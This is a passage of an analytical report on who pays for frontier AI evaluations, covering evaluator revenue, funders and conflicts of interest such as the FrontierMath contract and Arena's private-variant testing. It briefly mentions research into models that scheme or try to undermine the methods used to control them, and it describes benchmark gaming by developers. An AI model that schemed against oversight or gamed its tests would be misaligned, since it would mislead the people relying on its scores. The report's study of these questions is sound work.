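Like Arena, Design Arena has large sales. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the company reached $60 million in annualised revenue a year after its July 2025 launch, mostly from a few large customers. Developers pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences, launch-day tests of models, and analysis of what went wrong. This revenue figure is an outside estimate, so it deserves less weight than the figure from Arena itself.

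Having few customers has not kept revenue low, because each can spend a great deal, but it does make the business fragile. If six developers supplied all of Design Arena's $60 million in equal shares, losing one would cost it $10 million a year. Yupp, which also asked the public to compare models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says Yupp had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying developers but never found enough demand for its product. Arena and Yupp sold a similar service to much the same customers, so Arena's success doesn't mean the next company to try this will do well.

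Liao's point about optimising against public tests applies less to Arena, since nobody can memorise prompts that visitors haven't written yet. Developers can still learn what voters like, and this seems to be much of what they are paying for. Arena said in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI drew on its evaluations to improve their models. Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models. Some of Arena's income is therefore better described as payment for help with model development than as payment for independent tests.

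Arena's competitors are much larger. The Next Web reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion early in 2026, and that Handshake's revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion in April. Each company earned about ten times as much as Arena did in June. The comparison is loose because a large part of these companies' revenue presumably goes to the experts they hire, whereas Arena's voters are unpaid. Still, it fits the start-up employee's guess about the relative demand for training and testing.

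There is less evidence about whether staff leave. The training market gives them good reasons to go, but that doesn't show how many have gone or whether their departures caused any company to fail. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are still in business, which counts somewhat against a strong version of Liao's argument. But without figures for their revenue and costs, outsiders can't tell whether customers or investors are keeping them in business.

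On the whole, Liao seems to have been right about start-ups that depend on a fixed public test, but wrong about evaluation businesses in general. The fastest-growing evaluation businesses get new material from the public for free and sell developers information that helps them improve their models. A small team that writes 200 very hard questions and wants to keep them secret has neither advantage.

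### Which sales have covered their costs

Commissioned work is the most likely to have covered its costs, since the maker can refuse a job that wouldn't. Epoch AI's policy of charging consultants' rates suggests that it at least aims to profit from its private projects. Some of the payments for commissioned work still come from philanthropic money. One of Harmony Intelligence's customers was a research funder, and METR, which hired Epoch AI to build a benchmark, is a non-profit.

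Reports based on public votes may also bring in enough money to cover their costs, but we can't tell from Arena's revenue alone. The company has to run its website and pay its staff, and somebody has to pay for the computing behind millions of free answers. It had raised $250 million by June and $200 million more in October, so it could spend more than it earned for several years. Investors might be happy with that, but a maker of hard tests seeking the same kind of financing would need to persuade them that the business could grow much bigger, which is difficult if its main product stops being useful in a year or two.

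Data companies' free leaderboards don't have to cover their costs. Mercor, for example, can treat APEX-Agents as advertising and pay for it with a tiny share of what it earns from training data. This subsidy could last as long as the leaderboard attracts customers. Such subsidies will probably fund many tests in subjects where developers buy training data, such as law and finance. A data company has less reason to pay for a test of whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, since it can hardly advertise training data that would make the model better at that.

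Verifier access has depended mainly on subsidies. It has one known buyer, which pays a fee of unknown size, and a philanthropy supported the pilot. Epoch AI itself also depends mainly on philanthropy, and in October 2026 it received a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The fee may still pay for some additional problems. A second and third buyer would help a great deal, because Epoch AI could sell them access to verifiers it has already written.

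No maker has publicly shown that it recovered the full cost of a fixed set of very hard questions by licensing them to several customers for testing only. The large sums go to companies that let customers train on the tasks. Scale AI keeps SWE-bench Pro's commercial set private, but there is no sign that it earns money from the set directly. Testing-only licences might cover costs in a subject such as bookkeeping, where hundreds of banks could each pay a little. That looks much harder in research mathematics or catastrophic risk, where the obvious customers are a handful of developers and the public gets much of the benefit.

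## Who pays for frontier evaluations today

Developers carry out most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to its evaluator and funders, and classed 68% as internal. The other 166 or so were done by outside evaluators, a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers they help evaluate.

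The outside evaluators also share many of their funders, which include charities, companies and governments. The study found significantly more concentration than chance would produce. Chance alone would produce some overlap. For example, if ten evaluators each had two funders drawn at random from a list of ten, about three of the funders would support three or more evaluators.

The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of spending, so a set of science questions that takes an afternoon to run counts as much as a risk assessment that takes a team months. The study also covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Charities often publish their grants, while developers' contracts with testers are usually confidential, so philanthropy probably looks more important than it is. Funding could be less concentrated than it looks if the hidden contracts come from dozens of banks and insurers,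 or more concentrated if they come from the same few developers.

### Developers

Developers' internal testing is probably the largest part of all spending on frontier evaluations, but they rarely publish what it costs. They also support outside evaluators with fees and with free use of their models, which can be worth as much as a fee. Epoch AI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős cost more than $220,000. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, enough for fewer than three studies of that size.

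In autumn 2026 developers also began to act on their promise to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors pay for its staff's time at Anthropic. By contrast, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites the Accenture deal as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation.

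OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers' intentions. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. At $200,000 a year each, their salaries alone would come to $400,000. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what the team could not examine.

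Developers have good reason to buy evaluations that help them decide on a release, keep a published promise or improve a model. They have less reason to pay for a comparison that a rival might win, or for research on harms that hardly affect sales. For example, their release reports contain little about bias or environmental impact.

### Philanthropic funders

Charities pay for many of the tests that developers have little reason to buy. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In its 2025 call for proposals, it offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. At the illustrative budget's $3,000 per task, including review, the smallest grant would pay for about 67 tasks and the largest for more than 1,600.

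In the call, Open Philanthropy asked for tests of AI agents on abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as automating AI research, undermining human oversight or carrying out every stage of a cyberattack. The tasks should challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Many safety tests can only "rule out" a danger, because a model that fails them is probably harmless but one that passes may be harmless too. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard enough to "rule in" a danger, meaning a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It also invited research on how to interpret test results and on how outsiders can test models securely.

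The auditors' ledgers would almost certainly not have qualified. Applicants who wanted to test some other ability had to explain specifically how a catastrophe would require it, and finding a duplicated payment is unlikely to meet that requirement. For-profit applicants were also held to a stricter standard. A bank or an accounting firm would be a better funder for the ledgers.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the first form and expected a full proposal to take another two to six hours. It has since closed the call.

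Short grants suit building a benchmark better than maintaining it. Epoch AI announced fatal errors in FrontierMath 18 months after its launch. A two-year grant that covered a year of writing problems before the launch would have ended six months before that announcement.

Several smaller funders support the same organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has supported both Epoch AI and METR. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, has also supported both.

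Charities sometimes also pay for a regulator's tests. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests whether models manipulate people. The results go to the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. A second grant pays FAR.AI, another research non-profit, to develop evaluations for a consortium that works for the same office. Such grants can start faster than a public contract, which matters when a legal deadline is close. But the regulator then depends on a donor's continued interest for evidence it needs to enforce the law.

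Many of these funders and evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that call for independent testing, grew on the movement's money. He also argues that many share staff and board members with one another, with the movement's charities and with industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also supports METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that such ties had drawn attacks on some evaluators just as the White House and industry were looking for evaluators they could trust.

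Some overlap is expected in a small field where few people have the necessary skills, and it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. But it probably affects which tests exist. Donors who worry most about catastrophe will fund tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack before they fund tests of whether it treats job applicants fairly.

### Epoch AI's published accounts

Epoch AI publishes an unusually detailed list of its funders. The donations below are those of at least $70,000 since June 2022.

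| Donor | Total listed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | Mostly general support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | Tracking AI models for biology |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
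| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not given | FrontierMath: Open Problems pilot |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the roughly $50 million in funding for which amounts are stated. Its largest grants were $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Without the October grant, its share would still be about 92%. The other entries are not fully independent of one another, because Tallinn gave $600,000 personally and is also the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money.

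Most of this money is not reserved for benchmarks. General support can pay for whatever Epoch AI thinks most useful, including research on computing and economic trends. One of Coefficient Giving's larger restricted grants, $2.74 million in March 2026, was for a public tracker of data centres. Apart from the Schmidt Sciences grant, the grants labelled for benchmarks total only $270,000. General support is still valuable to benchmark makers because it lets them move staff to an urgent correction without first writing a new proposal.

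In March 2025 Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, which had 300 problems at the time. If Epoch AI had spent all of it on checking those problems, it would have had $233 for each, or a little over two hours of a mathematician's time at $100 an hour. A typical problem takes longer than that to solve, so the grant could not have paid for a second expert to solve them all without seeing the answers.

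Epoch AI also lists its paid work, but it doesn't give prices and sometimes leaves out jobs worth less than $30,000. OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear three times each, and xAI and Anthropic once each. Some of these contracts paid for new tests and others for running existing ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, had Epoch AI evaluate its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath in 2026. xAI bought model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Other customers include the investment firm Bridgewater, the EU AI Office and the British government's technology department.

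Even at $1 million each, which looks high for most of them, the eight contracts with developers would total $8 million, compared with $50 million in donations. Epoch AI says it looks for partners who leave it full editorial independence, and it prefers projects with public results.

Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains on these stocks would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a group whose costs rise with AI progress, but it gives Epoch AI a small financial interest in the success of the industry it measures.

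### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research do similar work for some of the same developers but take opposite views of who should pay for it. METR relies almost entirely on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. But it uses large amounts of free tokens (model use that developers normally charge for) in its evaluations, research and internal engineering. If a developer withdrew them, METR would need to find much more money or run fewer tests.

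METR has become stricter about donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a policy that let developers' employees donate if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule probably costs METR a lot of money, because these employees include many wealthy people who care about AI risk.

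METR has nevertheless raised large sums. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million from a collaborative funding programme at TED, the conference organisation. This was METR's share of $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR plans to spend the money on several projects, including studying what AI systems can do autonomously, tracking whether they are improving themselves, assessing companies' risks and investigating incidents.

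Much of this money will be spent on staff. Barnes explained that METR has to recruit researchers who might otherwise work for developers, and that because developers' pay was rising fast, its hiring depended partly on fundraising. If such a researcher costs $500,000 a year, $71 million pays for 142 researchers for one year, or 28 for five. Developers can therefore unintentionally make independent evaluation more expensive by raising salaries.

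Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, and that evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries. To protect its independence, Apollo refuses fees that depend on its findings, as well as other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation and turns down work that would misrepresent its results.

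In January 2026 Apollo changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a non-profit. It had relied on grants, including $2,178,700 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*, and it still expects philanthropy to pay for some of its governance work and research.

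*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, falls between the two policies. It does not bar evaluators who work inside developers from charging fees, but it rules out payment that depends on the findings, ownership or control by a frontier developer, and other significant business with one. The last condition could become a problem for Apollo, which is also building software to monitor AI coding agents and wants customers at the frontier of developing or using them. None of the four rules Apollo has published would stop it from selling that software to a developer whose models it tests.

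METR's approach makes its independence easier to explain to outsiders, but donors end up paying for work that very rich companies want done. Apollo's approach makes the companies pay and could grow with demand, but outsiders have to trust that its rules are strong enough.

### Governments

Governments pay for evaluations mainly by employing people to run them. In 2023, the British government committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The institute also supports outside evaluators. METR names it as a donor, and anyone can use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. A tool like this is a good use of public money because every evaluator benefits from it, but none has much reason to build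 it for the others.

The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less money. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2024.

The European Union buys more of its expertise from outside. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for six lots of technical help to the AI Office, worth about €9 million in total. METR says a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Such contracts give evaluators a customer that is not an AI company, but the buyer specifies the work in advance, so they are less useful than general grants for testing unexpected dangers.

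Governments tend to pay for tests related to national security or to laws they have to enforce, and their priorities can change after an election. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one dropped "Safety". The new names suggest which projects will get money more easily, though they don't prove that the tests have changed.

Legislators can also make companies pay for evaluations, as Illinois will when its requirement for annual outside audits takes effect in 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation, but it mainly helps them advertise, since no company is required to hire them. Neither law puts much public money into new benchmarks.

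### Industry pools, prizes and investors

Developers have also pooled some money. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from its members and several philanthropic donors. The fund makes grants to independent researchers, including for evaluations. A pool lets a developer fund a test without choosing who runs it. However, contributions to this one are voluntary, and its starting sum was less than half the size of Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI.

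Prizes can pay either for questions or for answers. Humanity's Last Exam used them to attract questions. The ARC Prize, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet launched in 2024 with more than $1 million, rewards people who write programs to solve Chollet's ARC puzzles and who share their code. It has drawn attention and many attempts to a hard benchmark. But a prize for solvers does not pay the people who make the puzzles, so they need other funding. Such a prize may also shorten a benchmark's useful life by encouraging people to solve it.

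Investors have backed Apollo as well as Arena, and Apollo's first funding round attracted more offers than it could accept. Apollo raised that money to build its monitoring products, while donors support some of its research. This division makes sense because monitoring software probably stays useful longer than a hard test. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director with a special mandate to put Apollo's mission first, and it plans a second such seat if the board grows to six. For now, that director can object when investors want to cut unprofitable research, but can't outvote the other two.

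### When a large funder leaves

How long an evaluator can last after losing a funder depends on its savings and on how much of its budget the funder supplied. Suppose an evaluator spends $6 million a year and has $6 million in savings. If it loses a funder that supplied 30% of its budget, it can continue unchanged for 40 months. If the funder supplied 96%, which is Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's listed donations, it can continue for about 12 months. It would probably have to cut back sooner, because staff who see the savings running down may accept offers from developers.

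Income can fall abruptly, as it did at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that cites Redwood's tax filings, its revenue dropped from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. At that rate, the remaining assets would have lasted a little over two years.

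The figures don't establish that a funder withdrew, although the article presents them as showing the danger of relying on one source of funding. American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, which makes the following years look worse than they are. Redwood also survived, and in October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. It is safer to conclude that savings allowed Redwood to keep working through a year with almost no new income.

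Having several funders offers an evaluator some protection. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents a diverse funding base as a way for the organisation to grow and stay independent. METR also lists a broad range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. But a long list protects an evaluator only if its donors decide separately. If several follow the same advisers, or have their money in the same AI companies, they may all cut back at once.

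Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. The sums METR and Epoch AI raised in 2026 suggest that the best-known evaluators, at least, are no longer short of money. Unpredictability is still a problem, especially for small groups. When a funder that supports several evaluators changes its priorities, they all need new money at once and often approach the same few donors. Those that can't replace the funding may shrink, close, or turn to the developers, who have the most money and an immediate use for the work.

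## Conflicts of interest when the tested company pays

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when the company it tests can reward or punish it. An evaluator hired by a developer wants the test to be accurate, but also wants to be hired again. The conflict exists even if the evaluator behaves perfectly, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did. The best-documented case in AI testing is the contract under which Epoch AI made FrontierMath for OpenAI.

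### The FrontierMath contract

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and settled on OpenAI, which supplied money and technical advice. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else.

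OpenAI received both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI was still finishing that set in January 2025, so the set could not be used to check the first results. OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the material.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI did not agree until shortly before announcing its own score. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI told some of them, but many wrote problems without knowing. This mattered to the contributors because a mathematician might work for less, or take more care over secrecy, for a non-profit that measures AI than for a company that builds it.

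On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support the same day but did not say who owned the problems or had the solutions.

Those facts came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been informed. Meyer's *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (2025), a Fortune newsletter, quotes in its title the AI critic Gary Marcus's description of how OpenAI had presented o3. Marcus wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised for the secrecy and disclosed that the promise not to train on the problems was verbal.

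Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose such arrangements publicly. FrontierMath's web page now discloses OpenAI's funding and data access.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check this. A written promise would have been just as hard to check, but easier to enforce if a whistleblower had come forward.

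A developer can also benefit from having the answers without training on them. Suppose it tests ten versions of a model on 180 problems, and each version would get 40% on average. The best will score about 46% through luck. If the developer releases that version and announces that score, it exaggerates the model's ability. A company without the problems can't do this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), an academic critique of AI testing, argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. That seems right about the secrecy and the unequal access, regardless of what OpenAI did with the problems.

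### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, about 10%. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December.

*Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* quotes three innocent explanations from Epoch AI. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, given the model more computing power, or tested it on different problems. The December version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and Epoch AI's April test used 290.

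The change of problems can't be the whole explanation if the 180 were still among the 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have scored almost 16% on the 290. The model or the way OpenAI ran it must also have been different.

There is good evidence that both were. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it had a great deal of computing to spend on each answer. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's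 lead mathematician, wrote in a comment on the online essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI got its results with far longer reasoning times than users could get.

The low score is also evidence that o3 had not memorised the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, so a model that had learned them should have scored above 10%. This evidence is weak because the released model may have been trained differently from the December one.

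*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that developers frequently use unusual prompts and that third-party scores are often substantially lower than the developers' own. Such gaps can come from honest differences in method. Even so, a customer who saw o3's reported score of about 25% in December and bought access in April got a model that solved fewer than half as many of the problems, and only an outside test revealed the difference.

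### Later contracts

OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4. Two of its 50 problems are public, and the terms for the other 48 are stricter than the original terms.

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the problems | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, apart from the holdout | Yes | Yes |
| Original holdout of 50 | Yes | No |
| 28 private Tier 4 problems | Yes | Yes |
| 20 private Tier 4 problems | No | No |

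The Tier 4 holdout gives outsiders a simple way to look for cheating. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the 28 problems OpenAI has than on the 20 held out. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems over two runs, five of them in the holdout. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others. The difference could easily be luck, since if the eight solved problems were spread at random, at least five would fall in the holdout about 18% of the time. Still, the result gives no sign that OpenAI's access helped.

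In 2026, the year of FrontierMath's large correction, OpenAI paid Epoch AI to audit the benchmark's data. It is reasonable for the owner of a faulty test to pay for repairs, but the payment creates another conflict of interest. If auditors first checked the problems where OpenAI's models disagreed with the answer key, they would tend to find the errors that had lowered OpenAI's scores and miss those that had lowered its rivals' scores. The results don't suggest this happened, since the correction hardly changed the rankings and an Anthropic model ranked first.

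### Why influence pays more when scores matter more

Esposito and Zhang add a model of this temptation to their theory of benchmarks in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A developer can spend effort ℓ on influencing a test, which changes the weight ω of each task:

ω = ω⁰ + λℓa

Here ω⁰ is the weight the task would have had anyway, and a shows whether the task favours that developer. λ (lambda) is the test's susceptibility to influence, and is zero if the makers ignore all pressure. The developer's profit is

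Π = R(s) − C(e_q, e_b) − κ(ℓ)

R(s) is what a score of s is worth to the developer. C is what the developer spends on improving the model (e_q) and on doing well on this particular benchmark (e_b), and κ (kappa) is the cost of influence. The paper's fifth proposition is that developers have more reason to influence a test when its scores matter more and when its makers are easier to sway.

For example, suppose a developer's model finds 80% of duplicated payments but 40% of misdated invoices. It scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. The developer can put effort into persuading the auditors to include more duplicated payments. Suppose the cost rises as the square of the effort, so that one unit costs $500,000 and two units cost $2 million. The developer then chooses the most profitable level of effort.

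| Value of one percentage point | Susceptibility (λ) | Effort (ℓ) | Share of duplicated payments | Score | Profit from influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% | None |
| $250,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 60% | 64% | $500,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 70% | 68% | $2 million |
| $250,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 90% | 76% | $2 million |

Doubling either the value of a point or the susceptibility doubles the effort. Doubling the susceptibility also doubles the effect of each unit of effort, so the score rises by 16 points instead of 4. Test makers have little control over how valuable scores are, but they can lower the susceptibility, for example by fixing the mix of tasks before anyone has run a model on them.

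The example assumes that a score is a weighted average of task results. Esposito and Zhang need a similar assumption, but their formula for the score doesn't include the weights directly. The proposition is also about incentives, so it doesn't show how often developers act on them.

### Choosing what to test

Esposito and Zhang think funders usually exert influence through the choice of tasks, without anyone changing the weights. A funder can favour subjects in which its models are strong, leave out kinds of failure that would embarrass it, or retire a test when a rival takes the lead. Each decision may look reasonable. A developer that pays for a mathematics benchmark has not rigged anything, but the public learns more about models' mathematical ability than about whatever else the money might have tested.

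There is little direct evidence that developers have skewed outside tests in this way. It is easier to show that they choose among finished tests, and Baack and colleagues showed this with the 2025 announcements. OpenAI gave Epoch AI technical advice on FrontierMath, but no one has produced evidence that OpenAI steered the choice of problems towards its models' strengths.

### Early and exclusive access

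Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard now called Arena, shows how access can favour some companies even when nobody pays for a test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of its comparisons between models. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

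Users' prompts and votes are valuable because a developer can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena's *Our response* disputes much of this. It points out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. That objection is fair, but practice on real users' prompts probably gives a model some advantage with real users. Arena also says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

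Part of the dispute is about how open models are labelled. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones, and the two groups together come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

A company can also give an evaluator special access. OpenAI gave Epoch AI the raw reasoning of its o3-mini model on FrontierMath problems, and 14 mathematicians analysed 29 examples for Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores analysing o3 mini math reasoning*. Readers learned something they could not have learned otherwise, but an evaluator that hopes for more such material has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as does one that hopes for another fee.

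### Publishing only the best result

Singh and colleagues' most serious finding is that a developer could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, choose the best, and leave the other scores unpublished. They counted 27 Meta variants being tested in a single month before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

The gain from luck depends on how noisy the scores are. If 27 equally good models each take the same test, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Arena calculates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A model rated 11 points above another would beat it about 51.6% of the time. But in its reply Arena also cites a score with a margin of error of 27 points. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 equal models would start out about 28 points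 too high.

Arena says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has several authors who work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had something to gain. The paper discloses this and says the study grew out of Cohere's suspicion that Arena was showing its model too rarely.

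In its first reply, Arena said that it published only the score of the model a developer released. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed, because this did not address developers picking the best of dozens of versions and hiding the rest. Arena later announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. This corrects fairly well for lucky scores, but readers still can't see how many weaker versions the developer discarded. For that reason, Singh and colleagues wanted every score published and a limit on private variants of, say, three at a time.

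Choosing the best variant is more misleading when the public can't use that variant. Meta submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that differed substantially from the model it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

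Most of this happened before Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, so fees can't explain it. A leaderboard needs popular models to attract visitors, which gives the biggest developers some influence even when they pay nothing. Now that they also pay, Arena has more to lose by enforcing a rule they dislike.

### The hope of repeat business

A fixed fee doesn't remove auditors' temptation to please a customer, even if nobody threatens them or mentions the next contract. Suppose they get $400,000 whatever they find. If they expect a 70% chance of another contract at the same fee after a flattering report and a 40% chance after a harsh one, the harsh report costs them $120,000 on average.

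Epoch AI's history with OpenAI is mildly reassuring about this. OpenAI was already paying for Tier 4 when Epoch AI published the 10% score for o3, which embarrassed OpenAI in the press. OpenAI still paid Epoch AI for the data audit and for access to the Open Problems verifiers in 2026. But one customer's behaviour is thin evidence, and Epoch AI has large donors to fall back on, while a start-up with four customers might have been more nervous about publishing the score.

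### Shared owners and staff

Ownership creates a more lasting conflict than a contract does. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, the data company behind SWE-bench Pro, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Reuters soon reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but now planned to stop working with it. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, although it said it had started to do so before the deal.

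Scale said that it would remain independent and protect its customers' data. Its customers seem to have worried mainly that Meta would learn what they were training their models to do. Their reaction shows that an ownership stake can drive customers away before anyone has proved misconduct, but it is not evidence that Scale's benchmarks favoured Meta. Meta's rivals might be just as reluctant to give their unreleased models to an evaluator that was half owned by Meta.

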